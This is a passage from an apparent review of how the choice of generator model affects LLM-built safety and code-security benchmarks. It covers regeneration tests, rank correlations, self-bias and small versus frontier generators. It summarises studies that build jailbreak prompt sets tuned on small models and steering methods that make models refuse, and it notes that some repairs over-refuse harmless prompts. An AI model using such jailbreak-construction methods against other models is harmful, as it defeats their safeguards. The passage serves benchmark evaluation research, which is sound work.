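This is decent evidence that the downward trend for GPT-oss-20b doesn't depend on the original generator. But with only one target, there is no ranking to compare, and this target has one of the steepest declines of the 15 in the main study. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking rose from 44% to 60% on the original version as the text grew longer. Including it would have shown whether exceptions to the trend also persist with the second generator, and would have added a target related to that generator.

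Fu's team also tried a third generator, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which produced valid items for 72, 96 or 90 of the 100 requests, depending on how it had to split them. The researchers don't separate refusals from other failures. Since a generator may fail mostly on the most harmful requests, a fair comparison would use only the requests that both generators split successfully.

### Why a high rank correlation can mean little

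In IDP-Bench, each scenario describes someone who could share data that involves several people. The model being tested answers nine questions, such as who else the data concerns and whether sharing it would be appropriate. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the original scenarios. For the regeneration test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 short cases, and 17 of the resulting scenarios passed the automated checks. To save computing time, the researchers also asked each question in one wording instead of five, so the generator is not the only difference between the two versions.

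Hussain and colleagues report a Spearman's rho of about 0.93 between the two rankings. Their published scores give a lower figure:

| Target | Original version | Claude's version | Rank, original | Rank, Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.9% | 82.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3% | 85.6% | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.2% | 81.7% | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 86.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4% | 71.9% | 5 | 5 |
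| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 69.9% | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.0% | 64.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 45.4% | 8 | 8 |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/504, or 0.83. Among the top four alone, it is −0.4.

Even a rho of 0.93 would be weak evidence about the generator's effect, because the targets range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and almost any competent test will rank a 1.5-billion-parameter model below a 72-billion one. If the four smallest targets always finished in the same order and the top four finished in random order, rho would still average 0.88 and could never fall below 0.76. It would reach 0.93 in 9 of the 24 possible orders. The actual rho of 0.83 is lower than that 0.88 average.

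The data can't show whether the ranking of the four best models depends on the generator. The four models' original scores lie within 1.1 points of one another, and 17 scenarios are far too few to separate them. On Claude's version, Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama-3.1-70B by 3.9 points, or six answers out of 153.

Changing the judge has a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six targets with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. Kendall's tau between pairs of rankings averaged 0.89. The safest and least safe targets rarely changed rank, and nearly all the reversals were among the four in between. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test for AI that acts in the physical world, researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the judge. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, but on one part of the test, three models within 1.9 points of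 one another changed order.

A report would be more useful if it gave the agreement among closely matched targets separately. In IDP-Bench, 24 of the 28 pairs of targets kept their order, but all four reversals were among the six pairs at the top.

### A finding that changed

One of IDP-Bench's main findings is that models struggle to judge whether sharing is appropriate, and that larger models do better. On the original version, with the same judge as in the regeneration test, five of the eight target models scored below 77% on this question, and the smallest model scored 64.9%.

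On Claude's version, no target scored below 82%, and the smallest target got all 17 scenarios right. If its true accuracy were still 64.9%, that would happen about once in 1,500 tries. The average across targets rose from 76.9% to 94.1%, and the larger models lost their advantage. Hussain's team says the regeneration test confirms that the results don't depend on the generator, but doesn't discuss these changes.

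The new scenarios may have made the privacy problem more obvious, but cutting the wordings down to one is another plausible cause. The correct answer to this question is always "no", so a wording that nudges models towards "no" would produce near-perfect scores in any scenario. Running the original 97 scenarios with only that wording would show which explanation is right.

The overall average moved by only 1.4 points, because accuracy on the other eight questions fell by nearly 4 points on average, which offset the rise on this one. A regeneration test should therefore compare each finding the benchmark's builders report, as well as the overall score.

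### Stable averages and changing winners

PatchBench ranks repair methods instead of models. The four methods, AST, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, all alter a model's internal activity as it runs to push it towards refusing. AST does this on every prompt, while the other three try to act mainly on harmful ones. A good repair blocks variations of the original jailbreak and still lets the model answer harmless prompts.

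For each jailbreak, the generator writes 19 harmful variations, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts that share its structure or its alarming words. Canesse and colleagues settled on their instructions after checking about 50 of these sets from Mistral Large, then had GPT-4o write new sets. These are the percentages of harmful prompts refused, with Mistral Large's version first and GPT-4o's second:

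| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.6 / 90.9 | 89.9 / 89.9 | 88.4 / 87.2 | 87.1 / 84.3 | 90.2 / 88.1 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 89.4 | 77.2 / 75.8 | 88.5 / 87.6 | 87.6 / 82.9 | 85.3 / 83.9 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 93.3 | 73.2 / 82.6 | 87.7 / 91.1 | 65.8 / 57.9 | 79.8 / 81.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 81.6 | 67.5 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 81.6 | 58.5 / 60.9 | 72.5 / 70.9 |

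The methods rank in the same order by average score on both versions, and Canesse's team concludes that the protocol is robust to the choice of generator. They attribute the changes in order on individual models to methods having nearly equal scores. AdaSteer and AST do have nearly equal scores on Llama and Gemma, but some of the differences are larger. AlphaSteer gained 9.4 points on Mistral 7B and lost 7.9 on Gemma, and these changes largely cancel out in its average. The method with the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts differed between the two versions on every model except Mistral 7B.

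The results on harmless prompts changed less between the two versions. The best method stayed the same on all four models, and AST was by far the worst on all of them, answering on average only 51.5% of harmless prompts in one version and 52.8% in the other. The study's central warning, that a repair can block harmful prompts well and still refuse far too many harmless ones, holds with both generators. But the method that blocks the most harmful prompts on Llama 8B is AdaSteer in one version and AlphaSteer in the other.

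It's hard to say how much of this is chance. Each percentage covers 1,000 harmful prompts, but these are 20 versions each of only 50 jailbreaks, and versions of the same jailbreak aren't independent tests. For a score of 80%, the margin of error is between 2.5 points (if all 1,000 prompts were independent) and 11 points (if there were effectively only 50). Resampling whole jailbreaks, each with all its versions, would give a more precise estimate of the margin.

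### Who runs the checks

In all four cases, the team that built the benchmark also ran the regeneration test. These teams know the pipeline and can run the test with little extra work, but they also have a reason to hope that the results will hold. A team whose first check fails might improve the instructions and try again, or drop the check from the paper. Readers would then see mostly successful checks even if many had failed. There is no sign that any of these four teams did this, and Hussain and colleagues note that reviewers had raised the issue of variation in data generation, which makes a check harder to leave out.

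There is better evidence that some papers summarise their results too favourably. Choi and Kwon describe the order of the four targets as preserved, although three of them changed places. Hussain's team reports a higher correlation than its scores support and does not discuss the change in a main finding. Canesse's team emphasises the averages. Fu and colleagues are more careful, noting that the exact safety scores still depend on the generated examples. All four teams published the detailed figures that make these problems visible.

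Benchmark builders could make such checks more convincing by choosing the findings, targets and second generator in advance, and by publishing the regenerated items with every target's answer to each one. Anyone could then run the paired comparison, which isn't possible with Choi and Kwon's totals.

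## A code-security benchmark built twice by separate sets of models

The four regeneration tests described so far provide little evidence about a generator's choice of topics. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had two separate sets of models each build a benchmark from scratch, including its topics. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a revised version in 2026.

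The benchmark tests whether language models write secure code. The target model writes a small web application, and a script then uses it normally and attacks it. The outcome depends on what the application does when it runs, so no judge model grades the target's work.

### Building one task

AutoBaxBuilder automates the work of building a benchmark like BaxBench, whose tests were written by security experts. BaxBench has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 web frameworks (toolkits for building web applications), according to LogicStar's *Introducing BaxBench* (2025). Each target gets a functional score, the share of its programs that work, and a security score, the share that work and also withstand the benchmark's attacks.

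GPT-5 is the generator for the main benchmark. It receives the titles of existing scenarios, a list of common weaknesses and the number of endpoints (addresses where the program accepts requests) to include. More endpoints make the task harder. GPT-5 then proposes a scenario, such as a service that turns a label, a value and a colour into a small badge image. It checks that the idea is new and writes a formal specification. Four models from different companies, including GPT-5, then each write a reference program for trying out the tests.

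Next, GPT-5 lists what the program must do and writes a functional test for each requirement. When a reference program fails a test, either the program or the test could be wrong, so GPT-5 first repairs obvious errors in the programs, using only their logs, and then revises programs and tests together. It rewrites a test from a summary of the problem, without seeing the programs' code, so that it can't easily tailor the test to one program. For example, the first badge test required output identical to an example in the specification. After running the test, GPT-5 decided that a correct program could lay out the badge differently, and replaced the test with a check for a valid image containing the right text and colour. At least one reference program must pass all the functional tests.

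GPT-5 writes the security tests last. It looks for possible weaknesses in the specification and in each reference program, then writes an attack for each type. It runs the attack on a reference program and checks the logs to judge whether the result is correct. If it judges the result wrong, it rewrites or discards the attack. If the attack correctly found a weakness, GPT-5 patches the program. If the attack failed because the program is safe, GPT-5 adds the weakness. It then runs the attack again. The pipeline accepts an attack only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one, and both versions still pass the functional tests.

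One risk for the badge service is that text from one user could run as code in another user's browser. The attack failed against a reference program that blocked this. It succeeded after GPT-5 removed the protection, so the test went into the benchmark. The pipeline dropped another test, which tried to overload the server, because it had not met the standard after five rounds. On average, the pipeline discards 1.4 security tests per scenario, and a finished scenario costs just under $4 in model fees.

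### Comparison with the experts' tests

Von Arx's team first ran the pipeline on the 28 BaxBench scenarios, keeping the existing descriptions and generating only the tests. They then ran the same target programs through the experts' tests and the generated ones. This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones between human-written and model-written questions because the topics and the targets' answers stayed the same. GPT-5 had no web access, and its training data ended before BaxBench came out, so it couldn't have copied the experts' tests.

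The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs and ranked the targets in the same order. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The best target's programs worked about 81% of the time, and two sets of tests that each passed a random 81% of programs would agree on 69% of them.

Agreement was lowest in four scenarios. In two, the experts' tests were wrong. One test read a duration in milliseconds as seconds, so it failed nearly every program that had set the duration correctly. The other two scenarios had ambiguous specifications. A misleading line in one of them led GPT-5 to expect that users must be logged in before they can register.

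The security tests differed much more. GPT-5's tests marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' tests did. The researchers found that GPT-5 tested the same weakness more thoroughly in 11 scenarios and covered additional types of weakness in six. A target therefore gets a lower security score from GPT-5's tests for the same programs.

GPT-5's tests also missed 164 programs that the experts' tests had marked insecure, or 7% of the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests. GPT-5's tests marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' tests did, so the experts' tests marked at most half of the 2,227, or about 1,113. GPT-5's tests therefore missed at least about 15% of the insecure programs that the experts' tests found.

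In 74% of the misses, GPT-5 had considered a suitable attack, but the pipeline discarded it during refinement. The most common miss was passwords stored without protection. The experts' tests check the program's database for them, but GPT-5 never proposed this check. If a second generator also omitted it, a regeneration test wouldn't reveal the omission.

One of the researchers examined all 71 of GPT-5's security tests for these scenarios and found one that was unsound. Three of the researchers and a colleague also rated the tests for 12 scenarios, six from BaxBench and six new. They judged the security test sound in about 97% of their ratings, and in 71% of the ratings for tests that made sense, they expected the test to catch most vulnerable programs. They agreed on this second question for only 23% of the tests. The raters were not independent of the project, but they did report that tests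 for overloading a server were often spurious, whether GPT-5 or the experts had written them. The main results leave those tests out.

### Two sets of forty scenarios

The team then used the pipeline to write new scenarios. On the 40 that GPT-5 produced, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of the 2025 models tested. It wrote working programs 83% of the time, but only 36% of its programs both worked and withstood the attacks.

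An early version of the paper also describes a small trial with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the generator. Claude's functional score was 95% on the three easy scenarios it generated, compared with 81% on GPT-5's ten easy scenarios. The researchers noted that Claude seemed especially well suited to its own scenarios. But the other targets also scored slightly higher on them than on GPT-5's benchmark, so Claude's scenarios may have been easier.

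The revised paper reports a larger experiment meant to separate these explanations. Gemini 3 Pro led a new group of models in building another 40 scenarios, and none of these models had been in GPT-5's group. The researchers then tested three groups of target models on all 80 scenarios: those that had built the first 40, those that had built the second 40, and six controls that had built neither.

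The two versions differed slightly in overall difficulty but produced similar rankings, with a Spearman's rho of 0.93 for one score and 0.91 for the other. That is high agreement for benchmarks with different scenarios, specifications and tests. It is also better evidence about the choice of topics than the four rebuilt safety benchmarks provide, although the two generators shared instructions, including the list of weaknesses to cover, which limited how far their topics could diverge.

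As with IDP-Bench, a high correlation is only weak evidence about how targets with similar scores compare. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had security scores of around 28% on GPT-5's scenarios, and 40 scenarios are too few to rank them reliably. A high correlation also doesn't rule out self-bias, the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote, because a builder could gain several points on its own benchmark without overtaking the next model.

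### Separating difficulty from self-bias

A builder's score can differ between the two benchmarks because one is harder or because the builder has an advantage on the one it helped build. The control models built neither, so differences between their scores on the two benchmarks should reflect only difficulty. Von Arx and colleagues fitted a regression to the controls' scores and used it as the baseline for the builders.

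Here is how this works with invented security scores, in percent:

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Predicted for second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | 10 | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| Control B | 15 | 19 | 22 | −3 |
| Control C | 20 | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| Control D | 25 | 36 | 34 | +2 |
| Control E | 30 | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| Control F | 35 | 47 | 46 | +1 |
| Builder of the first | 30 | 34 | 40 | −6 |
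| Builder of the second | 25 | 41 | 34 | +7 |

The line that best fits the six controls is y = 4 + 1.2x, where x is a model's score on the first benchmark and y is its predicted score on the second. The second benchmark is easier, and every control scored higher on it. The builder of the first benchmark scored 30% on the first and 34% on the second, where a control with the same first score should get about 40%. It therefore did 6 points worse than expected once it lost any advantage from having written the test. Comparing its two scores directly would miss this gap because it doesn't account for the difference in difficulty. The builder of the second benchmark did 7 points better than expected on the benchmark it built.

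Both differences are in the direction that self-bias would produce, but neither is statistically significant. The controls scatter around the line by a few points, and six controls are too few to locate it very precisely. For a new model that scores 30% on the first benchmark, the 95% prediction interval for its score on the second is about 32% to 48%. Averaging the differences for four builders of the same benchmark would narrow the margin from about ±8 points to about ±5, so a self-bias of 3 or 4 points could still easily go undetected.

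In the real experiment, von Arx's team found no significant systematic bias in favour of the builders. Because the experiment included so few models, this result is much better evidence against a large advantage than against a small one.

The experiment also had only two generators, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the scenarios and tests. The other builders only supplied reference programs. If only the generators had an advantage, a group average would dilute it. For example, a 6-point advantage for one builder in four would raise the group's average by only 1.5 points. The other builders might still benefit a little, because the generator adjusts the tests until they work on the reference programs.

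### Relatives in the control group

The regression also assumes that the controls have no advantage on either benchmark. This is doubtful, because all six are related to at least one builder. GPT-4o is an older relative of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older relative of Gemini 3 Pro. Two other controls are Claude models, one older and one newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote reference programs for GPT-5's scenarios.

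If models do better on tests built by related models, the baseline includes part of that advantage. Suppose all six controls in the table were related to the builder of the first benchmark and had half of its 6-point advantage. The line would then be 3 points lower, the builder's predicted score would be 37% instead of 40%, and its apparent self-bias would shrink from 6 points to 3.

When controls have relatives on opposite sides, the effects may cancel out and leave the line roughly where it was. But GPT-4o would then tend to fall below the line and Gemini 2.5 Pro above it. This extra scatter would widen the margin of error and make any self-bias harder to detect.

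The experiment can therefore show whether GPT-5 has a much larger advantage on its own benchmark than its relatives do, but it can't rule out an advantage that the whole family shares. Controls from companies with no model among the builders would give a cleaner baseline. Without them, the lack of significant bias is encouraging but not conclusive.

### What running the code can settle

Von Arx and colleagues say their pipeline limits self-bias because it relies on the results of running code, and they cite the experiment with two sets of models as evidence. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because both sets of models ran the code. Testing the explanation would require a third benchmark, built by a pipeline in which the generator only reads the programs.

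The idea is still plausible. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) traces part of self-bias to wrong answer keys. If a generator records its own mistake as the correct answer, it gets credit for repeating that mistake when it takes the test. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a certain function makes user input safe. In a multiple-choice test, that belief could end up in the answer key. In AutoBaxBuilder, however, an attack could succeed against a program that the model considers safe, and the logs would contain evidence of the model's error.

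GPT-5 still has to interpret those logs and decide whether each result is right. It also writes the attack and both the vulnerable and the patched versions of the program. Running the attack on both versions shows that it affects them differently, but not that the difference is a real security flaw. The pipeline partly protects against this by hiding the attack from GPT-5 when it adds a weakness. GPT-5 sees the program and the official description of the weakness, so it can't simply write a program that the attack will catch.

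Faulty tests can still get through. One test for a login service required a particular error code in response to a malformed email address, although the specification allowed two. Programs that returned the other code failed the security test without being insecure. According to the researchers, the test came to require that error code because many programs return it. A test like this favours target models with the same coding habits as the models that wrote the reference programs. Running the code also can't correct a biased choice of scenarios, such as a preference for applications that the generator programs well.

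A code-security benchmark is more reliable if the vulnerabilities it tests existed before the generator model was used. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to reproduce vulnerabilities from real software in isolated environments, together with patches for them. The models can still make mistakes in the setup, but they have less influence on what counts as a vulnerability.

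Most safety benchmarks have no comparable check. No program can confirm that an answer shows a desire for power, that a request deserves a refusal or that sharing a friend's medical history would be inappropriate. Programs can partly check other cases. In SSP-Bench's privacy test, a text search can show whether a target has revealed a planted detail. A log can show whether an AI agent deleted a file, but someone still has to decide whether it should have.

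For questions about power-seeking, the closest equivalent is the limit test from the 2024 study. A builder could use it to filter questions, keeping one only if a model picks the answer labeled as power-seeking when told to seek power and the other answer when told not to. But the test would rely on another language model's reading of the question, so it would miss any misunderstanding that model shared with the generator.

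## Small open-weight generators against frontier generators

Small open-weight models can probably do much of the supporting work on a safety benchmark, such as filtering out uninformative items. It's unclear whether they can write the items as well as frontier models. The regeneration tests from 2026 don't settle this, because they changed the generator's family along with its size, and their open-weight generators had at least 72 billion parameters.

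Building a benchmark also requires models that respond to candidate items. Builders use these responses to filter the items, as with a steering panel, or to tune the items until they produce the behaviour of interest. A small model may be good enough for this role even if it lacks the skill to write good items, because it only has to respond roughly as the eventual targets will.

### Small models as a filter

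When Deniz and colleagues replaced the steering panel for SSP-Bench, the safety ranking changed no more than in a rerun (tau was 0.928). The original panel consists of Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, three open-weight models from 2024 with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The team chose models from different developers so that the filter wouldn't depend on one model's refusal patterns. The replacements were gpt-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers call the frontier panel, although all three are among the cheaper models in their families.

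The targets' refusal rates changed by only 0.1 points on average, although larger changes in opposite directions could be hidden in that figure.

The two panels disagreed about individual items (Spearman's rho between their difficulty ratings was 0.69), so an item that was hard for the small models was often easier for the commercial ones. This disagreement barely affected the final ranking, probably in part because the panel has a limited role. Both versions used the same larger open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to score the candidates for the final selection. A builder who relied on three small models alone would therefore have a weaker filter than the one in this experiment.

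The final selection also has only a small effect on the ranking. When the team picked safety items at random from the candidate pool, 94.5% of target pairs kept their order between runs, compared with 96.6% for the real selection. Careful selection mainly spread the targets out: the share of pairs differing by more than one point rose from 85.2% to 94.2%. The steering panel had already shaped the candidate pool, so even the random items were partly filtered. Still, if a random choice from that pool works nearly as well, it's less surprising that the ranking stayed stable when the panel changed.

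The safety rankings may agree simply because the two versions of the benchmark share most of their items, in which case they would agree whichever panel did the filtering. The researchers don't report how many items the versions have in common, but they compare the two panels' difficulty ratings on 1,626 items, nearly as many as the 1,768 in the finished benchmark.

The hallucination test avoids this problem because its two versions have no questions in common. They contain 4,668 and 4,745 questions, and their average difficulty is almost identical (0.261 and 0.262, where 0 means that every model answers correctly and 1 that none does). Tau between the rankings was 0.96 to 0.98, depending on how the team scored the answers. It stayed at 0.97 when they left out the three commercial panel models, which were also among the targets.

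That is much better agreement than the team found between ordinary reruns of the hallucination benchmark, where tau averaged about 0.74. This is odd, because changing the panel can't make a ranking more stable than leaving it alone. The most likely explanation is that the panel comparison used far more questions than the 1,281 in the finished benchmark. The generator also takes its questions from Wikipedia passages, and the team suggests that a question's difficulty depends mostly on how obscure the facts are. If so, the choice of source material would matter more than the choice of panel.

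This is good evidence that 3-billion-parameter models can guide the construction of a benchmark that has fixed sources and a second round of selection. It isn't evidence about how well they write items, because the same language model, which the paper doesn't name, wrote the items for both versions.

### Tuning prompts on small models

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) gave small models more influence over the final benchmark. The researchers used published jailbreak methods to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, into a large pool of candidate prompts. They developed these prompts against four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (two versions of Llama, one Gemma and one OLMo), then kept the 500 that worked on the most models. The small models only responded to the prompts, so the study doesn't show how well models of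 that size write them.

The researchers judge the result by its effectiveness, the average rate at which targets give a harmful answer. If target i does so on a share sᵢ of the prompts, and there are m targets, then

effectiveness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

The next table compares ways of choosing 500 prompts from the pool, using ten targets that were not used to build the benchmark. Ten targets make 45 pairs, and a pair counts as separated if the two targets' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

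| How the team chose the prompts | Effectiveness | Pairs separated (of 45) | Original requests covered (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 | 190 |
| Most small models broken | 81.8% | 32 | 155 |
| Best prompt for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 200 |
| Best prompt for each request, then most models broken | 80.3% | 34 | 200 |

The original HarmBench requests had an effectiveness of 18.4%. Selecting prompts by their success on four small models produced a benchmark on which most target models, including much larger ones, do badly. In a wider test of 13 target models, ten gave harmful answers more often than the four small models did on average.

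Higher effectiveness didn't make the benchmark better at distinguishing targets. Random selection separated 39 pairs of targets, while selection purely by success separated only 32, because most targets failed most of the prompts. Selection by success also left out 45 of the original requests. A builder who wants a ranking would do better to take the best prompt for each request in turn, which is somewhat less effective but separates 38 pairs and covers every request.

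Zhang and colleagues report that all 13 targets in the wider test gave harmful answers to more than 60% of the prompts. A version of Llama 3 trained to resist jailbreaks, which appears in a separate table and was apparently not among the 13, gave harmful answers to only 7%. These results suggest that prompts tuned on ordinary small models also work on other ordinary models, but perhaps not on models with a different kind of defence.

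Which small models a builder chooses may matter more than their size. One of the four, Llama 2 7B, is known for refusing even harmless requests, and the team thinks this explains its relatively low failure rate. A prompt that gets past such a cautious model will probably get past many others, so an old and rather limited model could make a good filter.

The ranking of targets didn't depend much on any one generator family. Rebuilding the benchmark without the Llama models reversed 3 of the 45 target pairs, and leaving out Gemma or OLMo reversed 2. Rebuilding it with all four models but all new prompts reversed 4, so removing a family had no more effect than changing the prompts.

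The main experiments don't include a version of the benchmark tuned on frontier models. They show that small models can produce prompts that transfer, but they don't show whether a benchmark tuned on larger models would give the same scores or ranking.

### Running the pipeline

Zhu and colleagues compared models as engines for SafetyFlow, where the engine writes and runs the code for each construction step. Only one pair, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, differed mainly in size. Both models completed 80% of attempts at removing duplicates and 70% of attempts at filtering.

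Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate at removing duplicates (90%), and Qwen-Max had the lowest (70%). These rates probably come from ten attempts per model, as in the team's main test, which would mean nine successes against seven. Two models that each succeed 80% of the time would differ by at least two successes in about 40% of such comparisons.

The team counts a run as failed if the code has bugs or takes more than three days, so two engines could both succeed and still deliver different benchmarks. For example, the agents tended to treat prompts as duplicates only above a similarity of 0.9, which left many near-copies in the set, so the team fixed the threshold at 0.75. If each engine had chosen its own threshold, they would have kept different prompts.

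Fixed settings and ready-made tools like these leave less for the engine to decide, and Zhu's team found that the tools greatly improved success rates. The tools might also let a small open-weight model do the work, but the team didn't test one. The main engine, DeepSeek-V3, has open weights but 671 billion parameters.

### Writing valid items

The most useful comparison of generators on item quality comes from programming contests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had language models write tests that check whether a program solves a contest problem correctly and fast enough. Programs written by people supply the expected outputs, so the generator can't make those up. Its main task is to find inputs that expose faulty programs.

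The team mostly used GPT-4o, but also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and two open-weight models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, on 500 problems. They report precision, the share of programs passing the tests that really are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that pass. On the easiest problems, all four generators had a precision above 99%. The next table gives the results for the hardest group:

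| Generator | Open weights? | Precision | Recall | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 93.2% | 96.9% | 18 |
| Kimi-K2 | Yes | 87.1% | 98.0% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.2% | 98.0% | 47 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Yes | 76.8% | 98.8% | 76 |

(The last column is a reconstruction. The published percentages fit a sample of 255 correct programs, and the number of accepted faulty programs follows from that.)

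Qwen3-Coder's tests accepted about four times as many faulty programs as Claude's. Kimi-K2 did slightly better than GPT-4o, so open-weight generators aren't always weaker. These differences would not have shown up on easy problems, which suggests that benchmark builders should compare generators on the hardest items the benchmark needs.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of programs. In the main experiments, each solution-writing model wrote ten programs per problem. If the same was true here, one weak set of tests could let through ten faulty programs, and as few as three problems could account for the difference between GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder.

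This also compares open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones. Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters, and the paper doesn't specify which size of Qwen3-Coder the team used.

The instructions mattered more than the generator. In a related test on 653 problems, GPT-4o's precision on the hardest group was 48.9% when it wrote the test inputs directly. It rose to 84.5% when GPT-4o also wrote small programs to produce large or awkward inputs. Qwen3-Coder with the full procedure (76.8%) outperformed two older procedures that used GPT-4 (62.1% and 28.1%).

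Another experiment kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator and changed only the procedure for writing tests. In one contest problem, programs must find the most expensive meal that combines a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each. When Claude had to write the inputs and answers together, it never used more than five of each, so slow programs passed easily. The researchers think it kept to cases where it could be sure of the answer. In the other procedure, Claude wrote a slow but simple solution to supply the answers, along with programs that generated difficult inputs. Across 165 problems, this cut the share of faulty programs that passed from 32.5% to 17.7%.

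A safety benchmark could have the same problem. A generator that must write a dilemma and its answer key in one step may tend to produce dilemmas with obvious answers, and a small model might do this more often because it can reliably answer fewer questions. None of the studies described so far measured this, but asking for the scenario first and the key separately would be a simple precaution.

Weak generators make more errors on some tasks. GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably fill in the theory-of-mind template that GPT-4 handled well, and some open-weight models have failed to write usable tests in languages with little training data. The variety of a generator's output is less clearly linked to its ability. When researchers replaced the 2022 generator of power-seeking questions with a much newer one, one of two measures of variety rose slightly and the other fell.

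Filtering can remove many of a weak generator's errors, but usually not all. Suppose 60% of a small generator's items are valid, compared with 90% of a frontier generator's, and the same filter keeps 95% of valid items and 10% of invalid ones. Of every 100 candidates from the small generator, 57 valid and 4 invalid items survive, so 6.6% of the finished benchmark is invalid. For the frontier generator, 85.5 valid items and 1 invalid item survive, so 1.2% is invalid.

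If the faults that survive filtering are randomly inverted answer keys, a target whose true rate of safe answers is 80% scores about 76% on the small generator's benchmark and 79% on the frontier generator's. Random errors don't change how targets rank, but clustered errors can. Clustered errors may also be more likely to pass the filter if it is another small model that misreads the same items as the generator.

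### When the generator refuses

A frontier model may write better items but still be the worse choice, because it may refuse to write harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues used Dolphin 3.0, an uncensored open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, to add prompts to categories that had too few, but they don't say whether other models had refused. Fu and colleagues don't count Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's refusals separately from its other failures. These gaps make it hard to tell how often benchmark builders need an unrestricted model.

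SafetyFlow gives a rough idea of how much such a model adds. Removing the step that used Dolphin shrank the benchmark from 23,446 prompts to 19,885 and narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe targets from 33.4 points to 31.1. Most of the benchmark's ability to separate targets therefore came from its other material. The published results don't include each target's score without that step, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

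A generator's refusals can change how a benchmark ranks target models when they cluster in the most harmful categories. Suppose a benchmark should contain 30 severe requests and 70 milder ones. Target A gives harmful answers to 40% of the severe requests and 5% of the milder ones, while target B does so for 15% of the severe requests and 14% of the milder ones. On the full set, A's harmful rate is 15.5% and B's is 14.3%, so B is slightly safer. If the generator refuses to write half of the severe requests, A's rate on the remaining 85 requests drops to 11.2% while B's is still 14.2%, which makes A look safer. Replacing the missing requests with milder ones would widen A's apparent lead.

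Builders can prevent this by fixing the number of items in each category beforehand and using a second generator for any items the first one refuses to generate. They should then report which model generated each item, since the severe requests would come from a different model than the rest.

SSP-Bench may contain some softened requests. The generator was instructed to write direct harmful requests without fictional or hypothetical framing, yet two of the three example safety items in the paper involve a fictional scenario. The framing may be deliberate, because a separate step produced 53% of the finished items by rewording others. But a generator that tends to avoid blunt requests could produce the same pattern. Publishing each item's first draft and any later rewording would let readers distinguish the two explanations.

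An uncensored model may follow every instruction but still write clumsy or repetitive requests that target models easily recognise and refuse. Benchmark builders would therefore need to check its requests for difficulty as well as harmfulness.

### An experiment on size alone

None of the studies described so far varies only the size of the model that writes a safety benchmark. A researcher could isolate size by using a family such as Qwen2.5, which ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Three or four models from the family would write items from the same instructions and source material, with the same filter, judge and number of items per category. A frontier generator could be included for reference, but it would differ in family as well as size.

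Each generator should build its benchmark at least twice, to show how much the ranking changes between runs. Reruns would also provide a baseline for variety. In SSP-Bench, the average distance between a safety item and its closest match in another run was 0.41, where identical items score 0. If a small generator's runs were much closer together than a large one's, the small generator's items would be more repetitive from run to run.

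Researchers should keep the items they filter out. Reviewers who don't know which generator wrote each item could then check samples from before and after filtering for wrong answer keys, unclear wording and softened requests. If reviewers see only the items that passed, a small generator that lost half its output to filtering could look as accurate as a frontier generator that lost very little.

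The targets should include several with similar scores, and all should come from outside the generators' families, so that any advantage a model has on a test generated by its own family isn't confused with the effect of generator size. Each version of the benchmark would need about 1,090 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% in one target's safety score, at the usual 5% false-positive rate.

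A researcher could build all four combinations of a small or large generator with a small or large filter. If the small generator with the large filter matched the large generator, benchmark builders could write items with small models and use the frontier model only for filtering. If it didn't, the problem would be the small generator's items, and a better filter wouldn't be enough.

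## Whether models score higher on tests they wrote

A model often scores higher than it should, relative to other models, on a benchmark it wrote. This self-bias was substantial in experiments on mathematics and general knowledge, where most of it came from mistakes in the answer key. Several benchmarks with better-checked answers show little or no self-bias, including the code-security benchmark by von Arx's team. Few studies have measured self-bias on safety behaviour, so estimates of its size there depend on which of its causes also apply to safety benchmarks.

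### Comparing a model with its peers

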